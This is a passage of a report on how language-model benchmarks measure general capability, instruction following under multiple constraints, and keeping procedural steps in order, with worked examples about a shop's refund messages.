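Evidence about instruction following itself comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 1,500 of these models and identified three factors, which matched general problem-solving, instruction following and advanced mathematics. Every model had a score on all six benchmarks, so there were no missing scores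 to estimate.

They also trained several models directly on IFEval, an experiment that gives stronger evidence than correlations. The IFEval score of Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 12% to 50%, and that of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 16% to 63%. None of either model's five other scores changed by more than three points. Some of the gain may be specific to IFEval, because the models were trained on it, but the result shows that a model's score on a test of constraints can change a lot with little change in its other scores.

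The three-factor structure fitted models built on four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, but fitted some others badly. Jin and colleagues also concluded that better instruction following raises mathematics scores, probably because a model must interpret the problem correctly and give its answer in the required format. If so, mathematics and instruction-following scores correlate partly because mathematics benchmarks also test instruction following.

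In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. In their preferred statistical model, each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. A tenfold increase in a language model's parameter count was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, on the study's scale, but almost no change (−0.08) in the factor specific to IFEval. Instruction tuning was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a small fall in the general factor.

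Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone. The new order was similar to the published one overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the published top 1% (out of more than 4,000), only one stayed in the top 1%. Nearly all of the highest places in the published ranking therefore depended on something other than general capability.

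These results may differ from IFBench's high loading among the 156 models because the two populations of models are different. The Open LLM Leaderboard contains many variants of the same base models, some with instruction tuning and some without, which can have similar knowledge but very different IFEval scores. Artificial Analysis mostly tests finished products, whose developers have usually worked on both knowledge and instruction following. Instruction following may therefore look like a separate ability in the Open LLM Leaderboard data but like part of general capability in the Artificial Analysis data.

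The number of factors also depends on the tests and on the rule for when to stop adding factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. Two models with nearly equal arena ratings, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different profiles across the eight. One factor is labelled "Instruction following & generation", but a language model helped choose the labels, and one of the tasks associated with this factor mainly tests whether a model avoids false statements. The online shop could not conclude from a high score on this factor that a model keeps to a word limit.

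### Size, release date and the general factor

A strong general factor may reflect differences in model size rather than a general ability. Large models tend to beat small ones on every test, so scores on unrelated tests will be highly correlated in a sample that mixes the two. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was partly a stand-in for model size.

To test this, he used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. He dropped 181 models with incomplete results instead of estimating their scores. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. After he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

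Kearns also compared statistical models of the same scores. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. His own version, which included model size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, produced two large factors with 41% and 36%. Leaving out model size but keeping the curve gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The S-shaped curve, rather than model size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, which weakens the result as support for his argument.

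Time has a similar effect, because each year's models are better at nearly everything than the previous year's, and a sample spanning several years mixes weak old models with strong new ones. Krakauer therefore divided his models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component's share peaked at 92% in the period from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Only four models in the last period had all the scores he needed, too few to establish that the general factor has weakened.

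The studies differ so much in their models, tests and treatment of gaps that their percentages do not estimate a single quantity:

| Study | Models and tests | Missing scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | No method stated | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, from an index of 39 benchmarks | Estimated from five similar models | First component about half, weak second one |
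| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Fewer than three gaps allowed per model | Three correlated factors |
| Jin and colleagues | Over 1,500 open models, 6 benchmarks | None missing | Three factors, one tied to IFEval |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 subtasks | Incomplete models dropped | Correlation partly due to size |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Researchers ran the tests themselves | Eight factors |

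### Why the general factor rarely settles a close choice

Buyers usually choose among a few models near the top. A benchmark's high loading on the general factor helps much less with that choice than with choosing between a leading model and one from three years ago, which buyers seldom have to do.

Suppose a dimension such as constraint compliance has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, g, and the residuals are normally distributed and independent of g and of each other. A standardised score has a variance of 1, and g explains 0.8² = 0.64 of it. This leaves a residual variance of 0.36, so the residual standard deviation is 0.6.

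Suppose model A is 0.2 standard deviations ahead of model B in g. Its expected lead on the dimension is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But each model has its own residual, and the difference between the two residuals has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. B scores higher if this difference favours it by more than 0.16, which is 0.19 of a standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, that happens about 42.5% of the time, so choosing the model with the higher g is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

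The chance of a reversal falls as the gap widens, and it falls faster when the loading is high. The last column below uses IFBench's loading among the 156 models.

| A's lead in g (standard deviations) | Chance B is better, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.861 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 41.9% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 34.2% | 17.3% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The correlation of 0.8 holds across all models, which differ widely in g. Leading models differ little in g, but their residuals may vary as much as before. If the standard deviation of g is only 0.2 among leading models and that of the residuals is still 0.6, the correlation between g and the dimension falls to about 0.26. The general factor then explains about 7% of the variation in the dimension among these models, compared with 64% across all models.

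High general capability still offers some protection. With a loading of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average in g has less than a 0.5% chance of falling below the average model on the dimension. But the online shop needs a minimum level of performance, and the average model may be far below it. If that minimum is one standard deviation above average, the same model has about a 16% chance of falling short of it.

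In real data, models from one developer probably share strengths and weaknesses, as the Claudiness component suggests, so their residuals are not independent. Some of each residual is also measurement error, so B's apparent advantage might disappear if someone repeated the test. A buyer can find out whether the advantage is real only by testing both models on that dimension, preferably more than once.

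### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that one ability, which improves their models at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to improve all of the abilities.

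In a deep world, the shop could expect a more capable model to be better at checking the delivery date before it pays a refund, even if no developer had trained for that. In a contingent world, this skill would improve only if somebody worked on it, so a model could rise in the rankings for years without getting better at it.

Correlations alone are not enough to distinguish between the two. Krakauer notes that psychologists have had the same dispute about human intelligence, and that tests can correlate without any single underlying ability if they draw on overlapping processes. For example, if there were 100 small, independent, equally important skills and each test drew on 80 of them at random, two tests would share 64 skills on average and correlate at about 0.8. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though none of the skills was general.

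Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make exceptions seem more common than they are.

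Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar test, giving ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate. The standard benchmarks also mostly use text, so the weak correlation may reflect poor vision more than a separate reasoning ability.

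Training experiments could provide clearer evidence, because researchers can improve one ability and see whether others improve too. The IFEval experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the contingent explanation, since large gains on constraints brought almost no gains elsewhere. But it used small models and narrow training, and broader training might carry over to more tasks. Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on agents and programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, though they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

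## Measuring instructions that carry several constraints

Prompts used at work usually have several constraints. The online shop's confirmation message has to stay within 60 words and include the refund reference. The shop might also want the message to be in the customer's language, give the amount in euros and end with a fixed phrase. A model that rarely breaks any single constraint may still break at least one in a large share of its messages.

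### How small error rates add up

Suppose a prompt has n constraints and a model meets each one with probability p, whether or not it meets the others. It then meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With ten constraints and p = 95%, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of meeting each constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
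| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The multiplication also magnifies differences between models. A model that satisfies 99% of constraints leads one that satisfies 95% by four points when each prompt has one constraint, and by 30 points when each has ten. IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints, so two models with similar scores near the top of that test may differ a lot on prompts with more constraints.

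*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with between 1 and 12 constraints at a time and checked every response with a program. With one constraint, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they met 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Many of the constraints, such as avoiding a common letter, were harder than any a shop would set. The models would have handled more constraints at once if all of them had been ordinary. For example, when the only constraint was to include certain words, they succeeded 98% of the time.

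Although p fell as constraints accumulated in that experiment, other researchers have found it fairly steady. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that accuracy on individual instructions changed little as their number grew, while accuracy on all of them together kept falling. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations with one, two or three format constraints. The models met between 33% and 40% of individual constraints at each level. But while 33.4% of responses were fully correct when there was a single constraint, only 20.5% were when there were two, and 12.5% when there were three.

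The formula is only reliable for one model at a time. Applied to Vasileva's average of 41%, it predicts that models will meet all eight constraints in less than 0.1% of prompts, but the actual figure is 5.7%. The average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the successes. For example, if one model meets 95% of constraints and another meets 35%, their average is 65%, and the formula predicts that they will meet all eight in about 3% of prompts (0.65⁸). But the first model meets all eight 66% of the time and the second almost never does, so their combined rate is about 33%. The same problem arises when some prompts are much easier than others.

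### When one failure brings others with it

If failures on different constraints are not independent, p and n do not determine how often a model meets every constraint. When a model meets each of ten constraints in 95% of responses, it could meet all ten in as few as 50% of responses, if no response contains more than one failure, or as many as 95%, if the failures always occur together.

Vasileva measured how often the constraints in 601 pairs failed together and found an average correlation of 0.067, which is close to independence. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, failures to write a fixed number of sentences had a correlation of 0.50 with failures to write an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, because a response with too few sentences breaks both constraints.

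Some constraints conflict. For example, a response can't both avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". Vasileva included 444 such impossible prompts, and no model passed any of them. The shop would create a similar conflict if it limited the confirmation to 60 words but required it to include the full 120-word refund terms. To keep conflicts out of the main test, Vasileva's software rejected about 98% of the random combinations of 12 constraints. Companies that add rules to a prompt over several years rarely have a filter for conflicting rules.

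Conditional constraints make failures cluster. Suppose the shop wants one kind of message if the parcel arrived within 30 days and another if it did not, and each kind has three constraints. If the model picks the right kind 80% of the time and then meets each constraint with probability 95%, it gets everything right in 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%, of cases. An evaluator who knew only that the model met 76% of constraints (0.8 × 0.95) and assumed that failures were independent would predict 0.76³, or about 44%. Nested conditions, where one choice leads to another, add more points at which one mistake makes everything after it wrong.

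### Constraints that models have not practised

To test whether models had overfitted to IFEval, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the 58 constraint types in IFBench, such as using two statements for every question or putting a given word at an exact position in a given sentence. They added most of these constraints to real chatbot prompts, one or two per prompt, to make 300 test prompts. As in IFEval, a program scores the responses.

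Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so this gap does not prove overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence of it. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but changed the numbers, for example setting limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. It scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range of numbers. In another, they added more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, which improved scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench.

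Some developers have trained on material that closely resembles IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers combined synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. Zhou and Shbita note that a training set for Tülu 3 has the same structure as IFEval.

IFBench scores later rose, reaching a best of 83.3% by November 2026. Some of that rise may come from the same kind of practice, since the 58 types are now public and developers can reward a model during training for passing such checks.

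### Sequences and conditions

IFBench and IFEval mostly combine constraints by conjunction, so the response has to meet all of them at once. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) added two other ways of combining them. In a sequence, the model completes several tasks one after another. In a condition, it chooses between branches and follows only the instructions for the right one. The paper's benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions, some of which nest these structures.

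Evaluators score each response with yes-or-no questions, 5,306 in all. GPT-4 answers the open-ended questions, and a program answers those about matters such as length. A later question can depend on an earlier one. If r is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the final result for a question is

r′ = r × r₁ × r₂ × …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the results of the questions it depends on. Suppose the shop tells the model to decline late requests politely and offer a voucher. The parcel arrived 45 days ago, but the model politely confirms a refund. An ordinary average would give it credit for politeness. In ComplexBench, politeness in the wrong branch earns nothing.

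The scores of three leading models from 2024 show how much the structure of an instruction matters:

| Model | Conjunction | Sequence | Condition | Sequence and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.886 | 0.780 | 0.724 | 0.609 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.873 | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.546 |

The three models score within about one point of each other on conjunctions, but GPT-4 leads Qwen1.5 by 13 points on instructions with both a sequence and a condition. A buyer who saw only the conjunction scores would find almost no difference between the models.

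The scoring rule accounts for part of the fall from left to right, because one early error cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. Wen and colleagues can defend the rule because it makes the scores agree more often with human judges. When judges compared pairs of responses, the scores matched their preferences 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it.

A model can also choose the right branch by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore grouped instructions that differed only in the fact that determines the branch, and counted a group as passed only if the model got every version completely right. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with nested conditions.

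### Instructions from working agents

Annotators wrote ComplexBench's instructions for the test, whereas Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, started from the standing instructions of 50 existing agents, including the coding tool Cursor. They paired these with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The resulting benchmark, AgentIF, has 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The constraints cover format, content and tool use, such as which functions the agent may call.

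OpenAI's o1-mini met the highest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, followed the highest share of instructions completely, 27.2%. For o1-mini that share was 26.9%, whereas the pⁿ formula predicts about 0.2% for 12 constraints at 59.8%. The prediction is too low because some instructions have far fewer constraints than the average, some are much easier than others, and the evaluators skip conditional constraints whose condition does not apply. The formula therefore predicts AgentIF results poorly from the average, but even QwQ-32B left at least one constraint unmet in nearly three quarters of the instructions.

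Conditional constraints were the hardest. o1-mini met 59.8% of plainly stated constraints, 37.5% of conditional ones, and 80.8% of those that the prompt conveyed through examples. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the "if" part and retested the models. In more than 30% of cases the model now succeeded, so it had probably misjudged whether the condition applied. In the rest it failed even when the constraint was unconditional. A shop could avoid some of the misjudgements by having ordinary software check the date and then give the model only the instructions that apply.

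Models almost never completely followed instructions longer than 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues suggest splitting up such instructions, but this doesn't always help. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the parts of each ComplexBench instruction one at a time, its score fell from 0.682 to 0.652, perhaps because early mistakes carried over into later steps.

### When the answer also needs knowledge

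A response can meet all its constraints and still give the wrong answer. In an experiment with mathematics problems in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), models met over 94% of the constraints to include certain keywords, but their average score on the problems was 84%.

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds a simple instruction to multiple-choice questions from five datasets on knowledge and reasoning. The instruction might be to print the correct answer in capitals, write a number in words or sort the wrong options. The model scores a point only if its output exactly matches the expected text, so it has to know the answer and follow the instruction.

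Every model tested in 2024 did much worse when it had to follow an instruction about the answer than when it only had to give the letter of the correct option. GPT-4o fell from 0.81 to an average of 0.52, a relative drop of 36%. Most other large models lost between 37% and 53% of their score, and the smallest ones lost more than 80%. Scores fell even when the instruction did not change the answer, for example when it applied to numbers and the answer was a word.

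The instructions also changed the order of some models. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium knew more of the answers than Google's Gemma 2 27B, but did worse as soon as it had to do something with them:

| Task | Phi-3-medium | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the letter of the correct option | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Print the text of the correct option | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Change the text, e.g. to capitals | 0.19 | 0.25 |
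| Add one to a numerical answer | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Reformat the answer, e.g. a number in words | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Find the correct answer, then process the other options | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Process all the options | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Average of the last five | 0.27 | 0.38 |

A ranking by knowledge would have put Phi first by three points, but a company that needed answers in a particular form would have done better with Gemma, which leads by 11 points on average and is ahead in all five kinds of task.

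A model can fail some of these tasks without ignoring an instruction, because they involve reversing text. This is hard for language models, which process text in chunks of several letters. Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can't Follow*, found that 66.4% of 256 models could name the first prime number after 10,000, while only 7.8% could extract letters from a word, reverse them and format the result. Each figure comes from a single prompt with a ten-second time limit, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. But difficulty with letters can't explain all of Gemma's lead over Phi, because Phi also does worse when the task is only to add one to a number.

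### Scores for newer models

The published results for ComplexBench and KCIF cover models from 2024. The most recent results on tests with several constraints cover newer models, but not the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The AgentIF score in the table comes from *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Best model tested | Constraints met | Prompts with every constraint met |
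|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| ComplexIF, format constraints (November 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 50% | 48.4% |
| ComplexIF, semantic constraints (November 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 76.5% |
| AgentIF (May 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | Not stated |

Claude Opus 4.7 scores less than eight points higher on AgentIF than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. IFEval scores rose to the mid-nineties over roughly the same period, so progress on short prompts has not fully carried over to long ones.

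ComplexIF combines format constraints from IFBench with semantic constraints, such as those on tone or audience. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts, which ensures that every task is possible. For the semantic constraints, that model was Claude Opus 4.6, so its first place on them may partly reflect this selection.

Scores also depend on a model's settings. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering, its score on format constraints rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and its responses became several times longer. In the main comparison, Anthropic's and Google's commercial models reasoned and nearly all the open models did not, so the ranking partly reflects this difference in settings.

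The models did not seem to forget constraints. In conversations of four to ten user turns, they met early constraints as often as recent ones. This may not hold for longer conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes research in which accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several.

### How much the critique of these benchmarks changes

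Zhou and Shbita also object that each complex-instruction benchmark covers only a narrow part of real use. This objection applies most to IFBench and Vasileva's test. Hardly any customer needs a message in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, so a low score on such constraints is weak evidence that a model will write poor refund confirmations. The objection applies less to AgentIF because its instructions come from working agents.

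Scores also depend on wording. Zhou and Shbita report that Dong and colleagues found IFEval scores can drop by up to 61.8% when the prompts are rephrased. This weakens the comparison between Phi and Gemma, since Murthy and colleagues settled on one wording for each instruction and Phi might have scored better with another. It is also unclear how much of the gap between IFEval and IFBench comes from unfamiliar constraints and how much from unfamiliar phrasing.

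The benchmarks' metrics are not comparable either. ComplexBench cancels credit after an early error, AgentIF counts constraints separately, and KCIF requires an exact match. GPT-4's 0.80 on ComplexBench and GPT-4o's 58.5% on AgentIF therefore don't show that agents' instructions are harder, and the last table doesn't show which test is hardest. Even the order of two models can depend on the benchmark. In Ren and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT-4o on AgentIF but trails it on FollowBench (68.9 to 70.4), which adds constraints one at a time.

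Using language models as judges adds further uncertainty. Zhou and Shbita report that ComplexBench scores for the same responses varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded them again, and by 2% to 4% between the English and Chinese versions. GPT-4's overall lead over Claude 3 Opus on ComplexBench, 0.800 to 0.788, is therefore weak evidence that it is better, especially as GPT-4 was also the judge. The ranking of the top four models on AgentIF is similarly uncertain, since less than two points separate them and GPT-4o does much of the grading. This uncertainty is far too small to explain GPT-4's 20-point fall between conjunctions and the hardest ComplexBench instructions, or the 22-point gap between plain and conditional constraints on AgentIF. It does not affect IFBench, KCIF or Vasileva's test, which use no model as a judge.

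Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses to the semantic constraints. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7, but it hardly changed the order of the models, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The choice of judge is therefore a smaller problem for a publisher who ranks models than for a shop that has set a minimum score of 80%, because it could determine whether a model passes.

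Judges are also more likely to make at least one error on a task with more constraints. Any two of the three judges agreed on about 95% of individual items, but the average task had 6.8 items. If disagreements were independent from item to item, two judges would agree on every item in only about 70% of tasks.

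## Measuring whether models keep steps in order and carry them all out

Researchers use three kinds of task to test how well models handle the order of steps. The model must restore the correct order of shuffled steps, write content in an order the prompt specifies, or carry out a procedure whose steps are already in order.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model might sort the shop's five shuffled refund steps correctly because it knows how refunds usually work, yet pay a customer before checking the delivery date when it carries them out. Another model might follow the numbered list perfectly but be unable to sort the shuffled steps. The shop has already written its policy down, so it mainly needs a model that can carry out the steps.

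### How to score an order

Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tested whether models could restore the order of recipe steps. One of their recipes, for an apple and cheese casserole, has six:

1. Cream the butter and sugar and add the cheese.
2. Mix in the flour.
3. Put the apples in a buttered dish.
4. Spread the mixture over the apples.
5. Bake.
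6. Serve four to six people.

Suppose a model swaps steps 4 and 5, so that the cook bakes the apples before adding the topping. The score depends heavily on the measure:

- Exact match is 1 if the whole order is correct and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.
- Step accuracy is the share of steps in their correct positions. Four of the six are, which gives 0.67.
- The longest common subsequence is the largest set of steps that come in the same relative order in both lists, even if other steps come between them. Without step 4 the two lists agree, so five steps out of six count, which gives 0.83.
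- Kendall's tau compares every pair of steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, and the model has 14 of them in the right relative order and one in the wrong order.

With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, tau for n steps is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here that is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. A perfect order scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0.

| Model's order | Exact match | Step accuracy | Longest common subsequence | Tau |
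|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 5 4 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 6 1 2 3 4 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 1 4 3 6 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −1 |

In the second row, the model moved only the last step, but this pushed every other step out of position and reduced step accuracy to zero. The second and third rows also show that two measures can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

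None of the four measures accounts for the consequences of a mistake. If the model had swapped steps 2 and 3 instead, the scores would be the same. But the cook would only be putting the apples in the dish before mixing in the flour, which wouldn't change the casserole. An evaluator can account for consequences by listing the pairs of steps whose order matters and checking only those. For the refund, the list would put the payment after both the email check and the date check. But somebody has to write such a list for every procedure, whereas a program can calculate tau from any recipe.

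### Restoring the order of shuffled steps

Anika and Miah started with 5,000 recipes of six to eight steps and used a language model to select 1,740 in which the order matters, though some, like the casserole, still allow more than one order. They tested five models on 1,700 of them. Given three solved examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached a tau of 0.83 but put only 45% of steps in the correct positions. In a seven-step recipe, a tau of 0.83 corresponds to fewer than two of the 21 pairs of steps being in the wrong order. The model usually put any two steps in the right order, but a single misplaced step can shift several others out of position.

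Qwen3 8B without examples had the best result, with a tau of 0.92 and a step accuracy of 71%. The ranking also depended on the measure. Without examples, Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 3.1 on tau (0.73 to 0.70) but lower on step accuracy (29% to 33%).

Tau can stay steady while the number of mistakes grows with the length of the sequence. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort historical events by date, 20 times for each length of list. They used only events whose years the model had already given correctly, so ignorance of the dates does not explain the errors. The last column is calculated from tau.

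| Events | Exact match | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.6 of 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 2.7 of 45 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 12 of 190 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 116 of 1,225 |

When the number of events increased from 5 to 20, tau hardly changed, but the number of wrong pairs grew twentyfold. A user who needs the whole sequence to be right would learn more from the exact match score.

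A high tau can also hide missing steps. When GPT-4.1 sorted lists of US presidents, it left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, and in 64 it added names that were not on the list. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman removed the missing and extra names before calculating tau. For the longest list, of 43 presidents, the average tau was 1.00, yet no answer matched the correct list exactly, and 95% contained extra names. By the same method, a refund run that skipped the record in the order file but kept the other four steps in order would get a perfect tau. Evaluators therefore have to count omitted and added steps separately.

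Models that reason at length before answering did much better. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, sorted the presidents perfectly at every list length. But presidents have only one correct order, and many models have probably seen the full list many times.

Everyday procedures remain harder, even for newer models. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at restoring the order of the steps, got 63.0% of procedures exactly right. It got 86.8% right when there were two steps, where guessing would give 50%, and 33.1% when there were nine or more. Its score on a more forgiving measure, based on the number of changes needed to correct the order, fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

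Some of the answers marked wrong are probably valid alternatives. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a different order can still work, and longer procedures have more steps that can be swapped without harm. People checked 200 of the procedures, which GPT-4.1 had edited, and a majority judged only 81.5% of them correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's true score is therefore probably higher than 63.0%, and the decline with length may be less steep.

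StepBench also tests whether a model can identify a missing step from four options, detect a wrong step and write a full plan. Two models with similar scores for full plans can differ widely on the other tasks. Cohere's Command A wrote plans without a critical failure 67.4% of the time, and Qwen3 14B 66.2%. But Command A identified the missing step in 59.1% of cases and Qwen3 in only 24.9%, no better than guessing. Among the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Google's Gemini 3 Flash at putting steps back in order, while Gemini was better at finding missing and wrong steps.

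However, ordering scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with scores for full plans across the 14 model configurations, which ranged from a model with 4 billion parameters to leading commercial products. As with the general factor, a high correlation across such a wide range is of little help in choosing between two models of similar quality, even though it seems to support using one overall score.

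### Writing content in a required order

A prompt may specify the order of the content, for example that the shop's confirmation should name the mug first, then the amount, then the refund reference. An evaluator who checks only that all three are present would not notice if they were in the wrong order.

*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether 36 models could write a sentence using four given words in a specified order. If the words are "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", in that order, then "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" is correct, because any form of a word counts. The test used 192 sets of words, each in all 24 possible orders and with six versions of the prompt, which gave 27,648 prompts per model.

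| Model | All four words included | All four words in the required order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.9% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.8% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 41.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B nearly always included the required words but put them in the specified order in fewer than half of its sentences, a gap of more than 54 points. The later Llama 3.3 70B included all the words only slightly more often but kept them in order far more often. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-small missed words more often than Llama 3.1 70B but did better at the full task of including them all in order. A test that checked only for the words would have ranked Llama 3.1 70B above Phi-3-small, which is the wrong ranking for a user who cares about sequence.

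Llama 3.1 70B did respond to the instruction, since its sentences kept the listed order only 15.5% of the time when the prompt didn't ask for a particular order. Sakai and colleagues suggest that models default to word orders that are common in their training data. With one version of the prompt, for instance, Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote the same sentence about a dog jumping off a dock for every ordering of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water". Adding a good example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 74.4% to 87.8% but barely changed Llama 3.1 70B's.

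Some orders are awkward in English, which makes the task harder than arranging facts in a customer message. Still, every request was possible. Sakai and colleagues found that at least one of the 36 models could write a correct sentence in each case. They ran the open models in a compressed form to save computing costs, which may have lowered those models' scores. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

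### Executing an arithmetic procedure

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested execution by giving models a complete list of simple calculations. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and every step combines two earlier values. The model has no calculator and must return the last value. For example, with inputs of 5 and 8:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
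|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = 5, S2 = 8 | |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 |
| 2 | S4 = S2 × S3 | 104 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 13 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 − S2 | 5 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 × S6 | 40 |

The 55,000 procedures have between 5 and 95 steps and vary in their operations and inputs. The 15 models are all open and range from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. First-answer accuracy, the share of procedures for which a model's first answer is correct, fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

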